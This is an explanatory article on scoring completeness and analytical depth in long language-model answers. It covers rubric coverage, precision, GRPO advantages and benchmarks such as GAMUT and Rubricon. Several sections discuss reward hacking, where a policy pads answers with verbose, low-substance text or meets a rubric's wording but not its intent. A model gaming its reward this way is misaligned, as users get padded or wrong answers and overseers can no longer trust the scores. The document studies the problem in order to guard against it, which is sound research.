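# Measuring depth and completeness in language model answers, and what reward training does to them

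## Completeness, depth and length, and how a model is trained on a score

Large language models write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. People increasingly use them for questions that need long answers, such as a review of the evidence on a treatment or advice to a city on a purchase. These questions have no answer key, so researchers grade the answers on qualities like completeness and depth, usually with a second language model, called the judge. They use the grades to rank systems and to train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, receives scores for them, and becomes more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones.

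A grade used for training has to meet a higher standard than one used for ranking. A grade can be good enough for ranking and still rise for reasons unrelated to quality, and training pushes a model towards those reasons as readily as towards better work. Length may be one such reason, because a longer answer is more likely to include something on the grader's list. Without separate names for the properties of an answer, it is hard even to ask whether training on such grades produces better analysis or only more text.

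### Four properties of an answer

Completeness is how much of the necessary content an answer includes. A grading instruction in *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences between long answers, uses a scale of 1 to 5 and describes a complete answer as one that addresses every part of the question and "does not omit crucial elements". Completeness is distinct from factual correctness, which is whether the answer's claims are true. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, treats accuracy and completeness as separate categories, and *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that an accurate answer may still be inadequate if it leaves out key steps, risks or next actions.

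Factual accuracy and completeness require different checks. According to *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026), most work on the factuality of long answers breaks a response into small claims and looks each one up on the web. A smaller body of work starts with the facts a complete answer should contain and looks for them in the response. An answer of one true sentence scores perfectly on the first check but poorly on the second.

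Analytical depth is how far an answer explains causes, compares alternatives, weighs evidence and states the conditions on which its conclusion depends. A true and complete answer can have very little of it, as when it only lists facts. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a set of 100 research tasks for systems that search the web and write reports, scores comprehensiveness and "insight/depth" as separate dimensions and checks citations by a different procedure. *O-Researcher* (2026) describes the depth dimension as analysis that goes beyond simply aggregating information. Du and colleagues call their dimensions orthogonal, which seems a little strong, because depth requires some content. An answer can't weigh diesel against electric without the costs of both, for example, though it can list those costs without weighing them.

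*When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) argues that a single rate of factual correctness is not enough to evaluate a long report, because such reports contain both statements of fact and inferences drawn from them. Checking the facts on the web does not show whether the inferences are good.

Length is a count of tokens, words or sentences, and has no merit of its own. It is easy to confuse with completeness because an answer needs some length to be complete. Once an answer is complete, further sentences are padding, which is text that adds length but no needed content.

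All of this concerns the answer, but many current models first write a reasoning trace, the text in which they work towards the answer. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI had its model put the trace and the answer between separate pairs of markers so that software could tell them apart. Measuring one tells little about the other, because a trace of thousands of tokens can precede a two-line answer and a long answer can follow no trace. Graders mostly read the answer. Du and colleagues, for example, judge the finished report because they cannot inspect the internal reasoning of the commercial systems they test.

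### The electric-bus question

For example, a city of 200,000 people might ask a language model whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones, and receive two answers. The grader has a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for this one question, and the judge marks each criterion as met or unmet for each answer.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lifetime cost | 3 | met | met |
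| 2. Range and charging on the actual routes | 2 | met | met |
| 3. Emissions, including the source of the electricity | 2 | unmet | met |
| 4. Service during the change | 1 | unmet | met |
| 5. Conditions that would reverse the conclusion | 2 | met | unmet |
| **Coverage** | 10 in all | 7/10 = 0.7 | 8/10 = 0.8 |
| Sentences | | 10 | 40 |
| Sentences both needed and correct | | 8 | 12 |
| **Precision** | | 8/10 = 0.8 | 12/40 = 0.3 |

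Coverage is the weighted share of the criteria that an answer meets. Ryu, Kim and colleagues also call it rubric recall in *Eat Your Precision* (2026), and they pair it with precision, the share of an answer's sentences that are both needed and factually correct. To compute precision, they split the answer into units of about one sentence each and discard greetings, headings and transitions. A unit counts as needed only if it contributes enough towards some criterion, so repeating the price of batteries a fourth time doesn't count.

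B has the higher coverage, but 28 of its sentences are superfluous or wrong. Those sentences do not affect its coverage of 0.8, because every criterion in this rubric is a presence criterion, met by including something. A rubric may also have absence criteria, met by avoiding an error or a fault, and one of those could have lowered B's score. Precision counts the 28 sentences against B but does not distinguish the wrong ones from the superfluous ones. The distinction matters because a false claim about battery life could cost the city a great deal of money, while a digression on the history of the trolleybus takes up a minute of the reader's time.

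The rubric measures depth less well than completeness. Only criterion 5 bears directly on depth. An answer meets it by stating, for instance, that the case for electric buses fails if the depot cannot get enough power from the grid before the diesel fleet wears out. A does something like this and B doesn't, so B is more complete by the rubric but shallower on that criterion. An answer could meet the other four criteria with or without depth. For example, it could meet "lifetime cost" by copying one figure from a brochure, or by comparing how purchase price, fuel and yearly mileage trade off against each other.

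It would be too quick to call A the better answer. It is silent on emissions, which may well be why the city asked.

### From a score to a changed model

The model under training is called the policy. The method that most of the research on rubric rewards uses to train it is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for mathematical problems. It begins with sampling. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and because generation involves chance, they differ. Shao and colleagues drew 64 answers per question; DeepSeek-AI drew 16 for DeepSeek-R1, and so did Ryu and colleagues in their rubric training. Something then gives each answer a score, the reward, and the algorithm turns the rewards into advantages:

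advantage of an answer = (its reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Suppose the group for the bus question has four members and the reward is coverage. A scores 0.7 and B 0.8. Answer C meets only criteria 1 and 2 and scores 0.5; answer D meets only criteria 2 and 3 and scores 0.4. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.158, so the advantages are +0.63 for A, +1.26 for B, −0.63 for C and −1.26 for D. Training reinforces both A and B, and B twice as strongly. If C and D are left out, the mean rises to 0.75, the standard deviation falls to 0.05, and the advantages become −1 for A and +1 for B. Training now suppresses A, although its text is the same, because an answer's advantage depends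 on the other answers the policy generated. And because the advantage is divided by the standard deviation, a gap of 0.1 in a group of two produces the same advantages as a gap of 0.5.

If all the answers in a group score the same, every advantage is zero. The policy would learn nothing from four answers that each met only criteria 1 and 2, although all four omit emissions. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) states the general rule that the update depends on the spread of rewards within the group, regardless of how many answers are wrong.

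In the basic form of GRPO, every token of an answer receives the same advantage, though Shao and colleagues also describe a variant that scores each reasoning step. B's 12 useful sentences earned the reward, but the update also raises the probability of the other 28. The same applies to a reasoning trace. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first version of DeepSeek-R1, received its reward for a correct final answer and for putting the markers in the right places, with no constraint on the content of the reasoning. The trace still received the same advantage as the final answer because it was part of the sampled output.

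Two mechanisms limit each update. Clipping caps how much a change in a token's probability can contribute in one step. A penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, grows as the policy moves away from a fixed reference model. Neither mechanism measures whether the answer is good. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method, requires a second model of comparable size to predict how well an answer should score. GRPO uses the group mean instead, which saves memory.

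### Three sources of reward, all of them proxies

The advantage depends only on the reward function's output, not on where the rewards come from. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses this property to compute separate advantages for different reward signals from the same group of answers. In practice, developers get rewards from three sources.

A reward model is a model trained on preferences between pairs of answers to give any answer a single quality score. The preferences can come from people or from another model. For DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness reward, DeepSeek-AI had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare the two answers in each pair four times in random order and averaged the verdicts, and the resulting reward model scored only the final answer and left the trace out of account.

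The second source is a rubric with a judge, as in the bus example. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) write in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this approach is attractive because people can read the criteria, whereas a reward model represents overall quality only implicitly. The score then depends heavily on who writes the rubric and how.

The third is a checkable final answer. DeepSeek-AI used mathematical problems with a definite result, which the model put in a box so that a simple rule could compare it with the right one, and checked programs against a set of test cases. The bus question has no checkable answer, because nobody can verify a "yes" this year, and a bare "yes" would be a poor answer even if it turned out to be right.

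Each of these rewards is a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for the quality somebody wants. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as compression. Readers value many things in an answer, but the reward is a single number, so quite different answers can get the same score. A reward model reduces varied human judgements to one scalar or, if an AI judge supplied the preferences, reproduces that judge's blind spots. A check on the final answer gives a sound derivation and a lucky guess the same score. Coverage has the same problem. Suppose an editor cuts B down to its 12 needed and correct sentences, and none of the criteria it met depended on a false sentence. Its coverage is still 0.8. If the 40-sentence and 12-sentence versions are in the same group, they get the same advantage, so the reward doesn't favour the better text.

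Research on reward hacking examines what happens when training pushes a proxy hard. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. A proxy is hackable with respect to the true reward if there are two policies, π and π′, such that the proxy ranks π′ above π and the true reward ranks π above π′. In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house whose three rooms, an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, matter equally to the owner. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, no ranking reverses. If it rewards cleaning only the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic outscores one that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen, though the owner would prefer the second. Omissions are harmless as long as the omitted things together matter less than any one of the things included.

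The bus rubric omits truth and economy. If a reader cares more about those than about B's lead of 0.1 in coverage, a policy that always writes B and a policy that always writes A form such a pair. Skalse and colleagues also prove that over the set of all stochastic policies (those that choose with some randomness, as language models do), a proxy can be unhackable only in the trivial case where one of the two rewards is constant. But hackable means only that some change of policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one. They concede that this definition is conservative, because it leaves open whether a training run stopped after a limited number of steps would reach such a policy.

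Later definitions of reward hacking are based on the outcome of training. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) considers a proxy that correlates with true reward on the outputs of a base policy, the model before this training. It defines reward hacking as the case where optimising for that proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the base policy. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures reward hacking as the gap between the training reward and a quality signal independent of the training judge and the rubrics, so a run counts even if quality stays the same while the reward rises. I think this wider definition suits long answers better, because a run that makes answers three times as long but no better has failed users even if it did not make the answers worse.

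*Rubric Dropout* points out that a rubric-based judge applies the same criteria at every training step, and that many of them are generic lines such as "well-organized" that recur across prompts, which gives the policy a fixed target to exploit. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe policies that satisfy the wording of a criterion but violate its intent. One type they list is "verbosity exploitation", in which the policy pursues completeness by writing long answers of little substance.

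Mahmoud and colleagues separate two ways in which a rubric reward can diverge from quality. The judge can err, for example by crediting criterion 2 to an answer that discusses battery range in general and never mentions the city's routes. Or the judge can apply every criterion correctly while the rubric lacks one that matters, as the bus rubric lacks any criterion against false statements. A better judge fixes only the first problem. To detect judge errors, the researchers have a panel of three stronger models, which takes no part in the training, score the same answers on the same rubric. To detect gaps in the rubric, they ask strong judges to compare answers without seeing it. They treat the panel as a stronger reference and not as ground truth, because nobody can measure true quality directly.

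## Scoring completeness against a list of required content

Coverage measures completeness against a list of what a good answer to the question should contain. The evaluator gives each item a weight, a judge marks it as met or unmet, and the score is the total weight of the met items divided by the total weight of all items. In the bus example, B has the higher coverage score, 0.8 compared with 0.7 for A.

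That preference for B depends on the weights, and the calculation doesn't show which weights are right. If the evaluator had given criterion 5, which only A meets, a weight of 4 instead of 2, A would score 9/12 = 0.75 and B would score 8/12 = 0.67.

Some rubrics also contain criteria with negative weights, which describe a fault and take points from any answer that contains it. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a paper on writing rubrics automatically, gives the usual formula, which divides by the sum of the positive weights only. Suppose the bus rubric had a sixth criterion, "makes a false claim about battery life", with a weight of −2. If B contained such a claim, its score would drop to 6/10 = 0.6, below A's.

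### From nuggets to rubrics

The procedure is older than language models. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, used it in 2003 to grade answers to questions that call for several facts. A human assessor read the relevant documents and wrote a list of "information nuggets". *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) quotes Voorhees's account of the method, which defines a nugget as a fact for which the assessor could decide, yes or no, whether a response contained it. The assessor labelled nuggets "vital" if a good answer had to include them and "okay" if they were worth including but not essential. The assessor then looked for each nugget in each system's answer, matching by meaning rather than wording.

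The Pyramid method applied a similar idea to summaries. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, trace Pyramid's "summarization content units" back to nuggets. The method's distinctive feature is that it weights each unit by how many people include it when they summarise the same text. This replaces one assessor's opinion of what matters with a count, but it requires several people to write summaries.

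Pradeep and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o, for both of the assessor's jobs. The model reads the relevant documents, builds a list of short nuggets, labels each one vital or okay, and keeps at most 20. It then marks each nugget as supported, partly supported or not supported by an answer. The main score is the share of vital nuggets with full support.

One test question asked how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade. The model's list included four vital nuggets: the rulers sold slaves to Europeans, waged wars to capture more, exchanged slaves for firearms, and were crucial to the scale of the trade. It also included an okay nugget, that the trade increased slavery within Africa. The model judged that one system's answer fully supported the first and fourth vital nuggets, partially supported the third and the okay nugget, and did not support the second. On this sample,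 the answer scores 0.5 because it fully supports two of the four vital nuggets. Human assessors edited a similar list for the same question. Their version had separate okay nuggets for the sale of war captives, criminals and debtors, and the same answer contained none of them. An assessor who had merged these three nuggets would have counted one omission instead of three, so the score depends on how finely the list divides its subject as well as on what it includes.

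To see whether the automatic scores could replace human ones, Pradeep and colleagues ranked 45 submissions to the 2024 evaluation both ways. They compared the rankings by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. Averaged over 36 questions, the automatic ranking agreed closely with one based on human-edited nuggets and human marking (τ = 0.89). On another 20 questions, for which people had written the nuggets from scratch, τ was 0.73. Agreement within single questions was much weaker, with an average τ of 0.49 in the comparison with human-edited nuggets. It rose to 0.66 when the model used the human-edited list and did only the marking, which suggests that writing a good list is harder to automate than checking answers against it.

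The relevant figure for training is agreement within a question, because GRPO compares answers to the same prompt. Telling those answers apart is probably harder than the task Pradeep and colleagues tested, because the answers in a group come from one policy and should differ less than answers from 45 submissions. Some scoring errors will cancel out over thousands of prompts, but a consistent error, such as giving credit for a bare mention, will not.

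### Where the list comes from

Modern rubrics extend nuggets from facts to anything a judge can check in a text, including an explanation, a comparison or a caveat. Writing them also requires someone who knows what belongs on the list, and four benchmarks draw that knowledge from different sources.

Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria and weighted them by importance. Tkachenko and colleagues selected 1,704 of its questions, leaving out those with the shortest rubrics, and the selected questions have about 15 criteria each. In one, a user describes a friend who has eaten peanuts and has a swelling throat and trouble breathing, and asks whether over-the-counter medicine will be enough. Two models both answer that this is an emergency and that the user must call an ambulance and should use an adrenaline injector if there is one. The second answer also explains why antihistamines act too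 slowly and lists signs that the friend is getting worse. The first answer scores 0.21 on the physicians' rubric, and the second scores 0.34.

These answers might well save the friend's life despite their low scores, so a coverage of 0.34 does not mean that an answer is bad. Tkachenko and colleagues also found that HealthBench's physician-written answers do not score highly on its physician-written rubrics. Either physicians leave out things they consider important, or the rubrics list more than a good answer needs. If the rubrics list too much, a model trained towards full coverage would learn to write more than a physician would.

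For *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had people write criteria for each of 101 research questions, from consumer advice to history, without letting a model draft any of them. One person proposed the question and the rubric, a second criticised them, and a third did a final review. This produced 2,593 criteria and took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours per question. These "experts" had strong technical backgrounds and worked on topics they knew, but they were not necessarily specialists in the subject.

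The weights in ResearchRubrics run from −5 to +5, and criteria weighted 4 or 5, positive or negative, are mandatory. Marking them separately addresses a defect of the plain average, which lets an answer make up for missing something essential with several optional extras. Sharma and colleagues point out that an overall score of 60% may mean either a dangerous gap or a sound answer that lacks polish. Their formula still combines all the criteria into one number, so a reader has to check the mandatory ones separately to tell the two cases apart. Google's system scored highest of the three commercial research systems, at 68% with half credit for partly satisfied criteria.

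Expert labour on this scale is hard to repeat for every field. In *ResearchQA*, Yifei, Chang and colleagues (2025) used survey articles instead, reasoning that specialists have already described in them what matters in a field. A language model turned survey sections into 21,400 questions with reference answers, across 75 fields. It then drafted criteria from the reference answers and its own knowledge, removed duplicates, and kept about eight per question.

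Yifei and colleagues asked 31 researchers, nearly all of them doctoral students, to check samples of the list items. When the model had worked from its own knowledge alone, the researchers flagged 11% of the items as vacuous, erroneous or unclear, including some that cited papers that do not exist. Across the different ways of building the list, they thought 84 to 86% of items deserved at least a sentence in an answer, but they expected the answer to be worse without the item in only 69 to 74% of cases. By their judgement, more than a quarter of the items were ones a good answer could leave out, but omitting them still lowers its coverage score.

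ResearchQA also shows how coverage changes with answer length. Yifei and colleagues normally asked systems for about 250 words. When they lifted this limit on a subset of questions, the average answer from Perplexity's deep research system grew from 267 words to 1,431, and coverage rose from 76% to 85%. Coverage stopped rising beyond about 2,000 words. The longer answers were also about five times as long as those experts had written to similar questions in an earlier study, which averaged 289 words, and coverage doesn't account for the extra reading time.

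### GAMUT and its results

The fourth source is the web. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* introduces GAMUT, a benchmark of 1,813 questions like those a person wearing smart glasses might ask about something in view, such as what a dish is and how people prepare it. Gemini 3.1 Pro researched each question and drafted a rubric with supporting web passages, and human annotators then corrected the rubric over several rounds. Rubrics average about 15 checks, in three tiers: content that a correct answer must have, content that improves it, and background. The tiers carry 60%, 30% and 10% of the score, so that many minor checks cannot outweigh a few essential ones.

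GAMUT departs from simple coverage by allowing for questions where any of several options would do. For example, if seven dishes use an ingredient, the rubric has one top-tier check for naming at least two of them and seven second-tier checks for the individual dishes, so no particular dish is essential. Such flexible lists occur in 86% of the questions.

It also separates omissions from contradictions. Within a tier, with M checks met, P partly met, S missing and C contradicted, the score is

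(M + 0.5P − 2C) ÷ (M + P + S + 2C)

If the five bus criteria are equally weighted checks in a single tier, B meets four and misses one, so it scores 4/5 = 0.8. If B had also left out emissions, it would score 3/5 = 0.6. If it had instead got the source of the electricity wrong, it would score (3 − 2)/(3 + 1 + 2) ≈ 0.17. Getting a point wrong therefore lowers the score more than leaving it out.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 14 models tested for the August 2026 paper, with 58.7 out of 100. Omissions accounted for most of the lost credit. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers omitted 29% of the checked content and contradicted 4%, while those of the weakest model, Llama 3.2 11B, omitted 68% and contradicted 8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose to 73.7 when the question named the object in the photograph, so part of the difficulty was recognising the object.

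Penalizing contradictions can change how models rank. Claude Opus 4.8 met fewer checks than its predecessor, Opus 4.6 (45% against 49%), and omitted more, but it contradicted half as many, and GAMUT scores it higher, at 53.1 to 50.5. A developer who trained only on the share of checks met would push a model towards the older one's pattern of fewer omissions and more contradictions.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's first place may partly reflect bias, because the same model drafted the rubrics and served as the main judge. The benchmark's developers tested for bias in the judging by having Claude Opus 4.8 rescore everything, and the ranking did not change. But the rescoring used the same rubrics, so it could not rule out bias in them. If Gemini tends to include certain facts when it researches a dish, those facts are likely to appear in both its draft rubrics and its answers, which would raise its score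 under any judge. The human revision may have removed this advantage, but the reported results do not show whether it did.

It is also unclear why omissions are common. A model may leave out a fact because it never learned it, or because it has learned to answer briefly. The models were free to write at any length, and the ResearchQA experiment suggests that some could have scored several points higher by writing more.

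### A single rating instead of a list

It takes much less work to ask a judge how complete an answer is without giving it a list. *LFQA-HP-1M* instructs the judge to identify the main aspects of the question, look for them in the answer, and give a grade from 1 to 5. The judge in effect makes up a list without writing it down, and may make up a different one for the next answer to the same question. A reader who sees a grade of 3 can't tell what was missing. The judge is also told to consider whether the answer "accurately captures the main points", which mixes correctness into the grade.

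A rating without a fixed list needs no preparation, and the judge can give credit for a good point that nobody foresaw. In a validation on biomedical questions, the completeness prompt was about 70% accurate. In a statistical model that predicted human preferences from nine features of the answers, the completeness rating had the second-largest weight, after coherence. The model picked the preferred answer 68% of the time.

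None of these studies compared completeness ratings with coverage on the same answers. Yifei and colleagues came closest, but they used judgements of overall quality. A model asked to choose the better of two answers agreed with expert preferences 71% of the time. Combining its choice with the coverage scores raised agreement to 74%, which closed about a quarter of the gap to the 84% rate at which experts agreed with one another.

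A coarse scale also gives the policy less to learn from in training, because with five grades many of the answers in a group will tie. A rubric with 15 weighted criteria can separate answers that would all receive a 4, but whether those differences are worth reinforcing depends on the criteria listed.

### How lists go wrong

The most obvious fault in a rubric is a missing item. The bus rubric has no criterion on fire safety in the depot, so an answer that ignores the subject loses no points. Experts leave gaps too. RubricAtlas, discussed below under analytical depth, found that a single expert report covers about half of the relevant questions.

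Conversely, a list gives no credit for valid content that its writer did not foresee. Advising the city to convert only its short routes now and wait for cheaper batteries on the long ones may be the best advice available, but an answer that does so gets credit only for the criteria it happens to meet. GAMUT's flexible lists reduce this problem but don't remove it, since naming an eighth valid dish that is missing from the rubric neither raises nor lowers the score. The problem was worse when Tkachenko and colleagues had a model compare answers with an expert's reference answer and turn the differences into criteria. The new criteria treated the expert's particular choices as requirements and risked penalising other correct solutions, so they dropped the step.

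Judges may disagree about how to mark a criterion that covers two things. Criterion 2 of the bus rubric covers both range and charging. If an answer works out the range for each route but doesn't mention chargers, one judge may mark the criterion as met and another as unmet. Sharma and colleagues found that allowing partial credit made model judges less reliable. The judges' agreement with human experts, measured by macro F1 (1 is perfect agreement), was between 0.72 and 0.76 with two verdicts, and between 0.53 and 0.57 when "partially satisfied" was added. Tkachenko and colleagues instead require every criterion to test one thing. Splitting a criterion can increase the topic's weight, though. If range and charging each keep the old weight of 2, the topic accounts for 4 points out of 12 instead of 2 out of 10.

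Making a criterion longer doesn't solve the problem either. When Sharma and colleagues had a language model expand their criteria with qualifiers and examples, agreement on Google's system fell from 0.76 to 0.56. Adding short examples written by people raised agreement slightly.

Some items are so easy that any text on the topic satisfies them. One question in ResearchQA is how the frequency of terms in training data influences a model's numerical reasoning, and one of its criteria is whether the response discusses the correlation between the frequency of terms and numerical reasoning. Even a shallow answer would almost certainly meet this criterion. Yifei and colleagues used a filter against empty items, but it only required a criterion to contain at least one substantive word absent from the question, and "correlation" is such a word.

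An item that every answer meets does not change a ranking and has little effect in training, because it adds the same amount to every score. The harmful items are those that a bare mention satisfies, because a sentence of padding can then score as high as a paragraph of explanation. Criteria that require something to be absent can also be too easy, since an answer may meet them by saying very little. The balance between these and criteria that require something to be present affects what training does to answers.

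Rubricon removes easy and misleading criteria in two ways. A language model flags those that an evasive or weak answer could satisfy. The system also drops any criterion that a weak model's answers meet more often than a strong model's by over 10 percentage points. In the peanut example, the first draft of the rubric had 19 criteria, including one that the answer must not present itself as a substitute for emergency care. After one round of additions and removals, the correlation between the rubric's ranking of eight models' answers and the ranking by the physicians' rubric rose from 0.61 to 0.93. This was a showcase example, and the average gains are far smaller.

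Tkachenko and colleagues compared a strong model, GPT-5.1, with a weak one, the small Llama 3.1 8B. If the stronger model's answers are also fuller, a criterion that rewards mere mention will still clearly separate the two models, so the comparison will not remove it.

### Testing a list for gaps

Rubricon also checks for items missing from a rubric, which Tkachenko and colleagues call completeness probing. A model writes an answer designed to meet every criterion in the current rubric. A separate reviewer model then sees the question and this answer, but not the rubric, and lists what a high-quality answer would still need. Relevant omissions become new criteria unless the rubric already covers them.

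For the bus question, the first model would write an answer with a lifetime cost, a route-by-route range and charging plan, an account of emissions, a plan for service during the change, and the conditions that would reverse the conclusion. This answer would score 1.0, but the reviewer might object that it never mentions fire safety, which would then become a sixth criterion. The test is useful because scoring ordinary answers shows only which criteria they fail to meet. When an answer meets every criterion, any remaining fault must be something the rubric omits.

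A companion step, negative probing, has a model write answers that are deliberately bad in ways the rubric may overlook. Another reviewer identifies the defects, and the system turns them into criteria. Tkachenko and colleagues measured the effect of each step by the average correlation between rankings under the automatic rubric and rankings under an expert-written one, across four benchmarks:

| Stage of the first round | Average correlation with expert rubrics | Criteria per rubric |
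|---|---|---|
| Best first draft | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| After adding items from other drafts and from the prompt | 0.362 | 24.6 |
| After negative probing | 0.388 | 28.3 |
| After completeness probing | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| After removing easy or misleading items | 0.408 | 26.7 |

The search for faults added 0.026, and the later search for omissions added 0.007. The second gain may be smaller partly because there was less left to find by then. Still, these results give little support to the idea that a rubric improves mainly by becoming more complete. Merging all five of the system's first drafts produced 103 criteria per question and a correlation of 0.402. The finished rubrics had about a third as many criteria and reached 0.428 after a second round.

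Even 0.428 is a modest correlation, and the expert rubrics it refers to have gaps. The reviewer is also a language model. It can find an omission that the rubric's writer overlooked, but both will miss a consideration that models tend not to raise. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that human experts always review the result.

A better list seems to make a better reward. Tkachenko and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on HealthBench questions, one with Rubricon's rubrics and one with those of the strongest rival method. They then scored both on 500 unseen questions by the physicians' criteria. The first copy reached 0.739 and the second 0.708. When a different judge, Claude Sonnet 5, scored the same answers by the same criteria, the scores fell to 0.571 and 0.536. The copy trained with Rubricon's rubrics still scored higher, but changing the judge moved the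 scores about five times as far as changing the rubrics had.

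## Scoring analytical depth

Suppose answers A and B to the bus question both meet the criterion on lifetime cost. A explains that an electric bus costs more to buy than a diesel one but less to run, so it pays for itself only if it covers enough kilometres a year, and then checks this against the mileage of the city's own buses. B copies a manufacturer's figures, which show an electric bus costing less than a diesel bus over its life. Both answers get the same 3 points for coverage, but they should get different scores for depth.

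Evaluators have tried asking a judge for an overall rating of insight, giving the judge a scale that describes every level, and dividing an analysis into steps and checking each one.

### Ratings of insight

DeepResearch Bench rates research reports on four dimensions: comprehensiveness, insight or depth, instruction-following (how well the report keeps to the constraints in the request) and readability. Du and colleagues leave the details to the judge. For each task, the judge decides how much each dimension should count, writes its own weighted criteria under each dimension, and scores the report on them. It scores a reference report at the same time, and the final score is

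score of the report ÷ (score of the report + score of the reference)

A report with 6 points against a reference with 8 scores 6/(6 + 8) ≈ 0.43, and a report as good as the reference scores 0.5. Du and colleagues added the reference because, in early trials, the judge gave high scores to nearly every report it scored without one.

The references all came from Google's Gemini deep research system, which was also tested. It scored highest on depth, with 48.5 out of 100, ahead of OpenAI's system with 45.3 and Perplexity's with 39.4 (all early 2025 versions). A score near 50 therefore means that a report is about as deep as Gemini's reference, which may not be very deep.

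It is also doubtful that the depth scores measure anything the comprehensiveness scores don't. Across the 16 systems in the published results, the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.99. Du and colleagues argue that the dimensions are partly independent because OpenAI's system overtook Google's on instruction-following, but it did so by only 0.09 points. The correlation may well be high because strong systems are better at both coverage and analysis, and averaging over 100 tasks would hide pairs like A and B. Still, a judge that scored both dimensions from one general impression would produce much the same results.

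Yamada, Ikeda and colleagues (2025), in *An Open and Reproducible Deep Research Agent for Long-Form Question Answering*, rated insight without a reference answer. Their judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, gave each answer a whole number from 0 to 10. According to its instructions, an excellent answer goes beyond common knowledge, combines ideas in an original way, and points out connections that are relevant but not obvious. Recommendations must be practical, and strong ones include real cases that describe who tried the idea, what they did, and what happened. An answer with vague suggestions can't score above 8, but 8 is already in the range reserved for outstanding answers.

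Under these instructions, the judge could prefer either bus answer. A makes the kind of connection the instructions ask for by noting that the plan fails if the depot can't get enough power from the grid. But A is only ten sentences long and cites no other city, while B is longer and mentions two cities that already run electric buses, which the instructions also favour. The rating alone would not show which of these differences decided the judge's choice.

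Yamada and colleagues also used these ratings for training. They had a model answer each of 1,000 questions 20 times, picked the answers with the highest and lowest combined ratings for insight, clarity and (where they could measure it) factuality, and trained the model to prefer the higher-rated ones. On 100 new questions, the average insight rating rose from 6.52 to 7.50. Clarity rose more, from 6.71 to 8.18, and factuality barely changed, from 43.4 to 44.3. Because o3-mini rated both the training answers and the new ones, using the same instructions, some of the gain may reflect its biases. The researchers did not report whether the answers had become longer.

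### Scales with a description for every level

An anchored scale describes in words what each score means. *FinReasoning* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark of financial analysis, uses anchored scales from 0 to 5. In the part that tests depth, a model reads a passage from an industry report and answers an open question about it. Two judge models compare the answer with a reference answer and score it on these scales. The following table condenses the scale for causal depth and adds examples from the bus question.

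| Level | What the answer does | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives a wrong causal relation, or none | Electric buses cost less to run because they are quieter. |
| 1 | Describes what happens without explaining it | Electric buses cost less to run. |
| 2 | Offers a mechanism, but a superficial one | They cost less to run because electricity is cheaper than diesel. |
| 3 | Explains the mechanism clearly, but not its conditions | Each kilometre costs less in energy and repairs, and over the years the savings repay the higher purchase price. |
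| 4 | Shows why the effect must follow, what triggers it and where it stops | The savings grow with distance and the extra price is fixed, so only buses with enough kilometres a year repay it. |
| 5 | Adds sufficient conditions and considers what would happen otherwise | If the city halved its timetable, the same buses would no longer pay for themselves. |

On lifetime cost, A reaches level 4 and B stays at level 1. B's 28 superfluous or wrong sentences do not raise its score, because adding facts does not explain a mechanism. Unlike a bare rating of 7, the scale also gives a reason for the score.

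In Zhu and colleagues' score for justification and causal depth, the logical chain counts for 40%, and causal depth and professionalism count for 30% each. The top level for the logical chain requires several layers of reasoning, with A leading to B, B to C and C to D. This can again reward length. An answer might argue that electric buses clean the air, cleaner air reduces sick days, fewer sick days raise tax revenue, and the revenue will pay for more buses. This chain has more links than answer A's argument about mileage, but each link is weaker. The description does require the chain to be coherent, but the judge has to notice that this one isn't.

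Further scales cover comparison and critical thinking. A level 2 comparison states that one thing is higher or lower than another without explaining why, while a level 4 comparison covers several dimensions and draws reasonable conclusions. The critical thinking scale runs from no mention of risks to an active search for circumstances in which the conclusion would fail, as criterion 5 of the bus rubric requires. But Zhu and colleagues divided the questions into four groups of 300 and designed separate scales for each, so a question designed to test causal reasoning does not show whether the model compares alternatives well.

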